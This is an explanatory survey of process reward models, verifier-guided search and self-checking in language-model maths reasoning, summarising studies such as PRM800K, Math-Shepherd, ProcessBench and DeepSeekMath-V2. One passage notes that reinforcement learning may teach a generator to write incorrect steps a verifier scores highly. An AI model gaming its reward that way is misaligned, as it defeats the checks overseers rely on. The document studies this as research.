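In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems.

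*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoided the expense of human labels by using rollouts, which are automatic continuations of a partial solution, and checking them against the known final answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution eight times from a given step. Under hard labelling, the step counts as good if any of the eight continuations reaches the correct answer. Under soft labelling, its label is the share that do, so two successes out of eight give 0.25.

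A person judges whether a step is correct, while a rollout shows whether the completer can still reach the right answer from there. A rollout can therefore fail after a correct step if the completer is too weak to finish, or succeed after a wrong step if the completer corrects the mistake.

### Turning step scores into one score

To choose among finished solutions, a system has to reduce each solution's step scores to a single number. It can multiply them, take the lowest, or use only the last step's score. The method can change which solution the system picks, as these made-up scores show.

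| Solution | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 four times | **0.66** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.95** |
| C | 0.93 eight times | 0.56 | **0.93** | 0.93 |

If each score is the chance that its step is correct given the steps before it, the product of the scores is the chance that every step is correct. The product puts long solutions like C at a disadvantage, because every extra step lowers it. Using the lowest score avoids most of that problem but ignores the other steps. Using the last score works only if the verifier accounts for earlier mistakes when it scores the final step.

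In Lightman and colleagues' main test, the choice hardly mattered, with 78.2% accuracy for the product and 77.6% for the lowest score.

### Steering a search

A process verifier can also guide the generator while it writes. In a step-level beam search, the generator proposes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores them, and the search continues only from the few with the highest scores.

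The following problem takes four steps to solve. A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and burns 8 of the rolls. She sells a quarter of the rest and packs what remains into bags of 4. How many bags does she fill? The search in the table considers four candidates at each step and keeps two, so each surviving path gets two continuations. The scores are illustrative.

| Step | Candidates, with scores | Kept |
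|---|---|---|
| 1. Rolls made | 72 (0.95), 72 (0.93), 62 (0.20), 18 (0.10) | 72 and 72 |
| 2. Rolls not burned | 64 (0.94), 64 (0.92), 66 (0.15), 80 (0.08) | 64 and 64 |
| 3. Rolls left after sales | 48 (0.85), 16 (0.60), 16 (0.55), 60 (0.30) | 48 and 16 |
| 4. Bags | 12 (0.90), 4 (0.58), 44 (0.10), 64 (0.05) | 12 and 4 |

The search ends with two complete solutions and returns 12, the correct answer. The path through 16 mixed up the rolls sold and the rolls left, but the search also kept a better path. If the verifier had scored both versions of that mistake above 0.85, the search would have dropped the only correct path at step 3 and could not have recovered it at step 4.

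The search wrote 16 steps, the same number as in four independent solutions. If the generator gets each step right half the time and never recovers from a mistake, at least one of four independent solutions is correct 23% of the time, while this search with a perfect verifier finds a correct solution 63% of the time.

### Early results favoured step checks

The first large comparison used process verifiers only to rank finished solutions. A fine-tuned version of the GPT-4 base model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the solution that the process verifier ranked highest was correct 78.2% of the time. An outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process verifier's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome verifier's accuracy fell slightly with more solutions, a sign of overoptimisation,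 while the process verifier's did not.

That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. The outcome verifier had more than ten times as many, but the process verifier trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier version had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which the large process verifier labelled the solutions instead of people. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. They also estimated that labelling convincing wrong solutions, instead of randomly chosen ones, made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

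The process verifier also led on 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, where each method chose among 100 solutions per question. It got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for voting.

The process verifier still missed subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag are the colour she moved, so the chance is 2 in 6. The generator counted only one of the two and answered 1 in 6, and the verifier accepted every step.

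Math-Shepherd gave similar results without human labels. The table shows accuracy on the same 500 MATH problems when choosing among 256 solutions from 2023 open models.

| Generator | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Process verifier | Vote weighted by process scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

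The process verifier beat the outcome verifier by 1.7 to 4.1 points here, but by only 0.7 to 1.4 points on the easier GSM8K. Short solutions to easy problems have fewer steps that could contain an error, so step labels add less information.

The process verifier's lead also depended on the generator. With Mistral-7B, it picked the right answer for 37.3% of the MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for voting. Wang and colleagues then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the verifier's scores as the reward. After that, voting got 42.3% right and the verifier 41.1%. They concluded that the verifier was too weak for the improved generator. The training may also have taught the generator to write incorrect steps that the verifier scores highly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned process verifiers are as vulnerable to this problem as learned outcome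 verifiers, and proposes checking steps with programs where possible.

### Finding the first mistake

Best-of-N accuracy is an indirect test of a process verifier, because it counts only final answers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step-checking directly by giving a model a step-by-step maths solution and asking it to name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the benchmark's 3,400 solutions, to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level.

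Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors. At least three had to agree on each solution, and the team dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed. The test stops at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number.

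The score, F1, is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of a verifier's accuracy a on solutions with an error and its accuracy b on solutions without one. A verifier that accepts everything gets 0% on the solutions with an error and 100% on the rest, so its F1 is 0, while an ordinary average would give it 50%.

The experts found a wrong step in many solutions that reached the right answer: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. An outcome verifier trained only on final answers would treat all of these as good solutions. That is a serious problem for a user who needs a proof, though it may not matter if they need only a number.

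The open process verifiers of 2024 did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models did better than these verifiers when Zheng and colleagues simply prompted them to critique each step. The best open one of these models, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Hard2Verify, a later benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, tests step-level verification on frontier mathematics.

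### Why rollout labels mislead

While building process verifiers, the Qwen team at Alibaba learned how unreliable rollout labels can be. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of 7-billion-parameter verifier on labels from rollouts, from a language model prompted to act as a judge, and from people. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy over seven test sets, with answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

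| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training verifiers on human labels worked by far the best for locating errors, although there were fewer of these labels and they covered only MATH problems. On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data found the first error in 4% of flawed solutions.

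Rollout labels can mark wrong steps as good and correct steps as bad. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but the completer still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, by correcting the mistake or by luck. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, so hard labelling usually marks the wrong step as good. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it only 5% of the time. All eight continuations then fail 66% of the time, and hard labelling marks the correct step as bad.

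More continuations make the first kind of error more common. Wang and colleagues had already seen this when they compared hard labels with their own judgements on 160 GSM8K steps. The labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. The second kind of error rarely shows up on grade-school problems, because a good completer can nearly always finish them.

Best-of-8 ranked verifiers in almost the opposite order from ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is the misleading test, because a verifier that overlooks bad steps still gets full credit when it picks a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning. They also found that existing process verifiers often gave their lowest score to the step that states the final answer. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score therefore mostly turns these verifiers into outcome verifiers.

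None of the four verifiers beat majority voting, which averaged 66.2% on the same solutions. Coverage was 74.7%, so a better way of choosing among the solutions could have scored higher. A developer who wanted only the right final answer from eight samples would have gained nothing by using these step checks instead of majority voting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different models can also outperform process reward models.

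To fix this, the Qwen team kept only the examples where rollouts and the model judge placed the first error at the same step, which was about 40% of them. A verifier trained on these examples found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team used this filter for the verifiers it released as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

A more recent comparison, in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), also suggests that good step labels matter. The paper's new training method improved ProcessBench scores by 9.2% over ordinary step supervision on the same data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on far more step labels, still had the best overall result, and a verifier trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

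### Why guided search falls behind

A ranking error among finished solutions affects one choice, but beam search relies on the verifier at every step, and an error at any step can discard every correct path. Suppose a search keeps at least one correct path 95% of the time at each of ten steps. It then finishes with one 60% of the time. If each independent sample is correct 10% of the time, a single sample does far worse than the search, but the chance that at least one is correct rises to 57% with eight samples and 97% with 32. A wider search also loses all its correct paths less often, so the comparison depends on how quickly that risk falls as the search widens.

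Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that they don't become rare quickly enough. The study used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, with two kinds of verifier. One was a process verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The other was a value model, which predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right, but learns only from the outcomes of finished solutions. The search generated eight candidates at every step for each path it kept.

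On GSM8K, search guided by the process verifier scored more than 20 points higher than repeated sampling when each produced one finished solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by the value model fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The next table shows coverage with guided search minus coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the five difficulty levels of MATH.

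| Verifier and number of finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process verifier, 1 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Process verifier, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The losses were generally larger on harder problems, where search should be most useful. They grew further when the training data left out the difficulty level being tested. For value-guided search on Level 5 problems, the loss at 32 solutions rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

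Counting finished solutions also overstates the search's performance. The search generated eight candidates per path at each step, so it produced roughly eight times as much text per finished solution. Part of its early lead therefore came from extra compute, and at equal compute it would have fallen behind sooner.

To find out why value-guided searches fail, Yu and colleagues took failed searches and completed the partial solutions at each step to see which could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the generator had written a promising path, but the verifier ranked it too low for the search to keep it. This happened most often when few of the candidates were promising. Generating more candidates per step did not help and sometimes lowered coverage, because the verifier had more chances to rank a wrong step above a right one.

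Relying less on the verifier helped. When the search picked paths at random, favoring those with higher scores, it kept a promising path more often at each selection. The improvement was about 2 points on GSM8K and up to 12 points on problems unlike the training data. Another remedy is to let the generator back up. In experiments on writing test cases for Python functions, Botta and colleagues erased the last few tokens whenever a trained verifier rejected the text so far, which improved accuracy and efficiency.

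These results come from small models and from noisy labels with some steps missing, and Yu and colleagues did not try larger verifiers. They also measured coverage, which matters most when a reliable check, such as a proof checker, picks the final answer. If a vote or a reward model picks it, it may miss most of the extra correct answers in the larger pool, and guided search can still do better.

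### How often to check

Beam search usually checks after every step, but a "step" is often just a paragraph, and many checks add little information. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that over half the time a verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range across two steps. They built a search that checks once every g steps. With g = 1 it is ordinary beam search, and with g equal to the length of the solution it becomes best-of-N.

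Sparser checks also reduce the amount of text to generate. After each check, only the surviving paths continue for g − 1 steps before branching again. If the search keeps B₁ paths, gives each one B₂ continuations and needs L steps per solution, it generates

B₁(g − 1 + B₂)L/g steps and makes B₁B₂L/g checks.

With 16 paths, four continuations per path and 12 steps, checking every step requires 768 generated steps and 768 checks. Checking every third step requires 384 generated steps and 256 checks.

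The best spacing between checks depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of the three tested, did best on MATH-500 with a check every three steps. It reached about 88% accuracy, slightly more than with a check at every step, and used a quarter of the compute. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has no special maths training, did best with a check at every step. A stronger generator can write several correct steps in a row, so frequent checks have fewer mistakes to catch.

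Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, and larger budgets worked with less frequent ones. On AIME, which is harder still, all three generators tended to do better with less frequent checks at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the verifier's step scores may be less reliable on AIME, or that its problems need a broader search. If the first explanation is right, harder problems need more frequent checks only when the verifier can still judge the steps.

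They then used 250 separate problems to choose g for each difficulty level and budget, and tested the choices on MATH-500. The next table compares the most accurate settings with the fixed methods. DVTS is a version of beam search that explores more varied paths.

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Adjusted spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
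| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% |

The adjusted search used 51% to 59% as much compute as the other methods. This reduction is better supported than the gain in accuracy, since 0.9 points over DVTS is only four or five problems. The method also requires each problem's difficulty level, which is provided in MATH but not in a user's question.

Beam search beat best-of-N at the two larger budgets in this study, although guided search had lost to repeated sampling in Yu and colleagues' tests. Unlike those tests, this study scored the answer finally chosen. It also used newer verifiers and compared the methods at nearly equal compute.

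Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi reach the opposite conclusion about budgets in a June 2026 follow-up, *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*. They claim that larger budgets favour finer checks on both easy and hard problems, but their results on MATH-500 support this only for hard ones.

| Method | Easy, N = 4 | Easy, N = 32 | Hard, N = 4 | Hard, N = 32 |
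|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, finished answers checked | 88.3% | 89.7% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| Beam search, every step checked | 85.7% | 87.4% | 43.8% | 63.1% |

The theory behind the claim is also unsound. Its formula never puts the chance of choosing a correct answer below coverage, but a system can't choose a correct answer that isn't in the pool.

The two studies' measured results are compatible because they compare different spacings between checks. Krasniqi and colleagues compare checking every step with checking only at the end, while the 2025 study's advice is about checking every two, three or four steps. On hard problems with a large budget, checking some steps along the way can beat a single final check, even if checking every step is wasteful.

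Chen and colleagues also found that, with enough compute, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used every two steps beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step. At those budgets, spending compute on more accurate checks works better than spending it on more frequent ones.

### Verifiers that reason about each step

Letting a verifier write out its reasoning before it judges a step can make its checks more accurate. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, two process verifiers from 2025, work this way. On ProcessBench, the general models that beat the process verifiers of 2024 wrote a critique of each step, while those verifiers only output scores, which suggests why written reasoning could help.

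Written checks use a lot of compute. Suppose a search generates 64 candidates at each of ten steps, with 50 tokens per candidate, and the verifier writes 200 tokens about each one. The candidates take 32,000 tokens and the checks take 128,000. Chen and colleagues left generative process verifiers out of their experiments for this reason, citing Singhi and colleagues' finding that written checks are worthwhile only at large budgets.

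At equal compute, the extra accuracy may not make up for the smaller search. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, Krasniqi and colleagues report 75.9% on MATH-500 for GenPRM and 76.1% for beam search with an ordinary process verifier, a difference of one problem. Both solved 33.3% of the AIME problems, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Long chains of reasoning

It is unclear whether step checks help reasoning models, which often write very long solutions and correct their own mistakes. None of the experiments above used a process verifier to score such solutions, and the usual ways of combining step scores work poorly on them. Multiplying the scores penalizes length. If every step scores 0.99, the product is 0.82 for a 20-step solution and 0.13 for a 200-step one. If the lowest step score is used instead, a solution with a mistake at step 30 gets a low score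 even if the model corrects the mistake at step 40 and reaches the right answer.

Trying an idea and abandoning it isn't a mistake. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' test asks for an odd number t below 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. In one solution, the generator tried a value that failed, found t = 4, rejected it because 4 is even, and then found the correct answer, 17. Every step was true, including those that described a failed attempt. The generator solved this problem only 5.8% of the time, but the process verifier ranked this solution first among 1,860.

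Real mistakes that the model later corrects are harder to handle. A verifier trained on human labels would give the wrong step a low score, and a beam search might drop the path before the correction. With a verifier trained on rollouts, the search might keep the path, because a completer that can correct the mistake would still reach the right answer. This makes rollout labels poor at locating errors, but it could make them useful for steering a model that corrects itself.

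A developer can avoid the problem by checking only the final write-up, as Montgomery and colleagues did with their outcome verifier. The write-up is short and leaves out the abandoned attempts, so a process verifier could score its steps in the usual way. But the model produces the write-up only after it has finished reasoning, too late to save compute by stopping a failing attempt.

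## Can a model check and revise its own answers well enough to replace more samples?

Asking a model to check and revise its answers doesn't reliably improve them, but training can make self-checking much more useful. It's less clear whether self-checking can replace extra samples, because few studies compare the two using the same amount of compute, and their results are mixed.

### Judging, locating and repairing

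To correct an answer, a model has to judge that the answer is wrong, find the mistake and fix it. It can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the others. In an example from *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small maths model from 2024, had to find an angle in a figure containing an isosceles triangle. One of its solutions reached the right answer, 28°, but mistook an interior angle of the triangle for an exterior one.

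The model's critique was right that the solution contained a mistake, but attributed it to a right angle that isn't in the problem. The model's new solution again reached 28°, but included the false claim that the angles at B and C were equal. Since AB = BC, the equal angles are at A and C. Bilal and colleagues present this as a successful correction, although the new reasoning is also wrong.

Weakness in detecting wrong answers, locating the mistakes or repairing them limits the gain from revision. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. It flags half of its wrong answers, locates the mistake in 60% of those, and repairs 70% of the mistakes it locates. It then corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of its wrong answers. If it also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by 0.4 × 0.21 − 0.6 × 0.05, or 5.4 percentage points. If a tool always showed the model where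 the mistake was in the wrong answers it flagged, the gain would be 11 points.

If a system discards flagged answers and samples again, the model only has to judge its answers. In this example, revision fixes 42% of the wrong answers that the model flags, so it beats a fresh attempt only on questions the model solves less than 42% of the time. Revision may still do worse than a fresh attempt on very hard questions, because mistakes there are probably harder to find and fix.

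Language models seem to be particularly weak at locating mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models could correct their errors only when told where the errors were.

### What models could do before reasoning training

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, such as test results or a correct answer, and that revision sometimes lowered accuracy. The result applies to reasoning tasks and the models of the time. It doesn't rule out successful revision with useful feedback or by a model trained to revise.

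In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared ways to use a fixed amount of compute on a question. They compared revising answers in sequence with sampling them in parallel, and best-of-N with a search guided by a verifier. The best choice depended heavily on how difficult the question was for the model.

A likely reason is that a first attempt at an easy question often has the right approach and a small mistake, which revision can fix. On a hard question, the whole approach may be wrong, and independent samples are more likely than revisions to try a different one. The next table uses illustrative rates to compare four independent samples with one sample revised three times. On the easy question, a new sample is right 50% of the time and a revision fixes a wrong answer 70% of the time. On the hard question, the rates are 10% and 3%.

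| Use of four calls | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent samples | 94% | 34% |
| One sample, revised up to three times | 99% | 18% |

The percentages measure coverage, the share of questions for which at least one generated answer is correct, so something still has to pick out a correct answer. A system that could recognise how hard each question is would revise its answers to easy questions and draw new samples for hard ones.

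Snell and colleagues found that choosing the method by problem difficulty could be more than four times as compute-efficient as best-of-N. At equal compute, a small model with extra inference could outperform a model 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. A system without labelled questions must first use some compute to estimate difficulty.

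Later studies support choosing the method case by case. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method depends on the generator and the process verifier as well as on problem difficulty. With a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The system used a separate process verifier, so this result doesn't show that a model this small can check itself.

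*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared common methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating over 30 billion tokens. No method was best in every case. The reasoning models fell into two groups, which differed in how solution quality varied with length and problem difficulty. A rule such as "prefer longer solutions" could therefore suit one model but not another.

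### Checking inside a single chain of thought

A reasoning model can check and revise its answer within one response, without a second call or a separate verifier. When asked to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, it might try x = 1, substitute it into the equation and get 2 instead of 0. It might then write something like "wait, that's not right", try 2 and 3, and confirm that both work.

This makes sampling and verifying harder to separate. The response above contains three candidates and three checks, but a benchmark would count it as one sample. A single answer from a reasoning model may therefore use more compute than several answers from an ordinary model, so a fair comparison has to count tokens instead of answers.

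Unlike an independent sample, a later attempt in the same chain can avoid an approach that has already failed, but it can also repeat a mistake from earlier in the text. Attempts in a chain must also run one after another, while independent samples can run at the same time.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check and revise its answers without directly rewarding good checks, because a chain of thought that catches a mistake is more likely to end in a correct answer. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses which suggest that most text that looks like a check has little effect on the final answer.

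Phan and colleagues tested how well reasoning models recover from errors planted in their reasoning. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, they had GPT-5 write reasoning with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters then continued from the mistake. The researchers checked both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer the model wrote afterwards.

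Qwen3-4B often corrected the mistake in its reasoning, reaching a correct conclusion there on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH-500 problems. The DeepSeek models rarely did this on GSM8K. In 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion but the final answer was still right. In one case the reasoning concluded $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, so the models weren't just recalling answers from their training data. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't just solving the problem again.

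The models recovered far less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ended its reasoning with a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K problems and gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases. In the other combinations of model and test set, the recovery rate was between 0% and 9%. These figures exclude mistakes that a model corrected during its reasoning, because its conclusion was then right. The remaining mistakes had already passed whatever checks the model made, so a final check by the same model was unlikely to catch them.

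Phan and colleagues also found a way to strengthen error detection without training. They recorded the models' activations during final answers, and subtracted the average for ordinary runs from the average for runs that had recovered from a planted mistake. The words most associated with this difference included "Wait", "however" and "wrongly". Adding a multiple of the difference to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes and more accurate when they used extra inference compute, while subtracting it made them worse.

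### When longer thinking hurts

Budget forcing makes a model think longer by adding the word "Wait" when it is about to stop. Phan and colleagues review research that found notable gains from this method, but only up to a point. Models can also get stuck repeatedly questioning their own answers, which uses many tokens and often makes the answer worse.

Repeated checks can lower accuracy because the easiest mistakes get fixed first. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, and its first check fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. Accuracy rises to 65%. The remaining mistakes are harder to find, so a second check fixes only 5% of them while still spoiling 5% of the right answers, and accuracy falls to 63.5%.

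More rounds of separate revision don't steadily help either. Bilal and colleagues had Ministral-8B revise eight solutions to each problem in a set from the AMC, a school maths competition, then chose the final answers by vote. Accuracy was 45.0% after two rounds, 35.0% after three, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five. A single problem changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so much of this variation may be noise.

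### Training a model only to judge

Chen and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to check its answers also gets better at producing them. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. They rewarded one version of each model for solving problems and the other only for judging its own solutions correctly.

To create training data for the second version, the researchers had the model write several solutions to each problem, and a program compared their final answers with the known ones. The researchers dropped badly formatted solutions and problems where every solution was wrong. They then selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a wide range of problems, and the model had to judge whether each was correct. Without this balance, a model whose solutions were usually wrong could get high rewards by rejecting all of them.

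The table gives average accuracy and answer length across six maths test sets. The last column is for models whose training alternated between the two kinds.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Tokens | Trained only to judge | Tokens | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 | 40.3% |

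Models trained only to judge answers were about as accurate as models trained to solve problems, and their answers were much shorter. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge could write almost four answers with the tokens the model trained to solve used for one. Part of the difference in length may be because training on solving makes answers longer.

Some losses don't show up in the averages. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training on judging and 18.1% after training on solving. Alternating training almost closed the gap, at 17.7%.

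Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models could correct mistakes as they worked. They used GPT-4.1 to plant errors in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had each model continue from there. Training a model to judge made it recover much more often, while training it to solve problems helped only slightly. This suggests that the shorter answers come at least partly from better error correction.

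The models' verdicts also became more useful for choosing among answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model checked each of its own solutions, and the system combined the verdicts with a majority vote. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much the verdicts changed the vote's accuracy.

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
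| To solve | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Only to judge | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The gain on AIME is one more problem solved. These gains also required extra calls for the checks, and the comparison doesn't give the plain vote that extra compute.

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model a better judge, but this is less clear for the largest model they tested, which has 7 billion parameters. When it judged another model's solutions, training on solving raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, while training on judging raised it to 69.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% after training on solving and 62.3% after training on judging. The advantage of training on judging may therefore shrink further in larger models, which the researchers did not test.

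### Training a model to check its own proofs

Rewarding correct final answers can't teach a model to write rigorous proofs, since a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes a model trained to find and fix gaps in its own proofs before submitting them.

The developers first train a language model to verify proofs and report the problems it finds. Because this verifier can reject a proof for a flaw that doesn't exist, a second check, which the paper calls meta-verification, examines its reports. They then train the proof generator with rewards that encourage it to assess its own proof and fix the problems it finds. The generator needs to assess its proofs accurately, because if it rated every proof correct, it would leave the gaps unrepaired.

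As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to verify. The developers therefore run the verifier more extensively on difficult proofs and use the results, instead of human grades, as labels to train a better verifier. That verifier then helps train a better generator, and the cycle repeats.

Meta-verification matters most when the system checks each proof many times. Suppose, for illustration, that a single check finds a subtle flaw 20% of the time and reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of correct proofs. If the system rejects a proof when any of 16 independent checks reports a flaw, it catches 97% of the flawed proofs but also rejects 56% of the correct ones. If meta-verification removes 90% of the false reports and keeps 90% of the true ones, the system still catches 96% of the flawed proofs but rejects only 8% of the correct ones.

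But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 16 checks miss it. The system then labels the flawed proof as correct and trains the next verifier on that label.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results in competition mathematics and concludes that language models can learn to assess their own complex reasoning. It adds that such systems must still overcome significant challenges to solve research-level problems.

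### Why imitating good solutions scales worse

Another way to teach a model to revise is to show it examples of successful reasoning, including false starts and corrections. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that, under two conditions, this approach makes worse use of extra compute than methods that get feedback on which attempts succeed.

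The paper compares two groups of training methods. Verifier-free methods fine-tune a model to imitate correct solutions and give it no information about which are better. Verifier-based methods label the model's own attempts, then use the labels for reinforcement learning or to train a verifier for best-of-N. A reasoning model trained with rewards for correct answers belongs to the second group, even if no separate verifier runs when it answers a question.

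In the theorem, a model's score depends on how quickly it finds a correct solution within a budget of H tokens. The score is zero until the model finds one, then rises by one for every token left in the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that finds the solution after 300 scores about 700.

The first condition, heterogeneity, is that the untrained model's attempts at a problem vary widely in score. A model trained to imitate these attempts learns from quick and slow solutions alike, with no signal about which are better.

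The second condition, anti-concentration, requires a reasonable share of attempts to score well above the average for that problem. For example, if half the attempts score 200 and half score 800, a few labelled samples are enough to find good ones, but most samples contain nothing worth learning from if one attempt in a hundred scores 900 and the rest score zero.

With n training examples and a budget of H tokens, imitation can fall short of the best achievable score by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. The verifier-based method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. If n grows in step with H, so that n = H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays about constant. At H = 10,000, for example, H/√n is 100 and H/n is 1.

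The first bound describes a worst case, so imitation doesn't always do this badly. Setlur and colleagues found that both conditions held for a Llama model on MATH problems, where about a quarter of correct attempts scored well above average. When they grouped problems by heterogeneity, the verifier-based method outperformed imitation by 2.6 points in the medium group and 4.7 points in the high group. In the low group, imitation did better by 2.1 points, because the solutions were similar enough to copy and the verifier made mistakes.

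### Revision against sampling at equal cost

Setlur and colleagues also compared revision directly with extra samples. They trained a version of each of two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to keep revising until it ran out of tokens. Each training example combined a random number of wrong solutions with a correct one, following the method of Snell and colleagues. For comparison, they drew independent solutions from the original model and returned the one that a trained outcome verifier scored highest.

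On MATH, with budgets between 512 and 8,192 tokens, best-of-N reached the same accuracy as revision using an eighth of the tokens and less than a sixth of the training data. The budget counts only the tokens the generator writes, but a verifier that only reads and scores solutions adds little compute.

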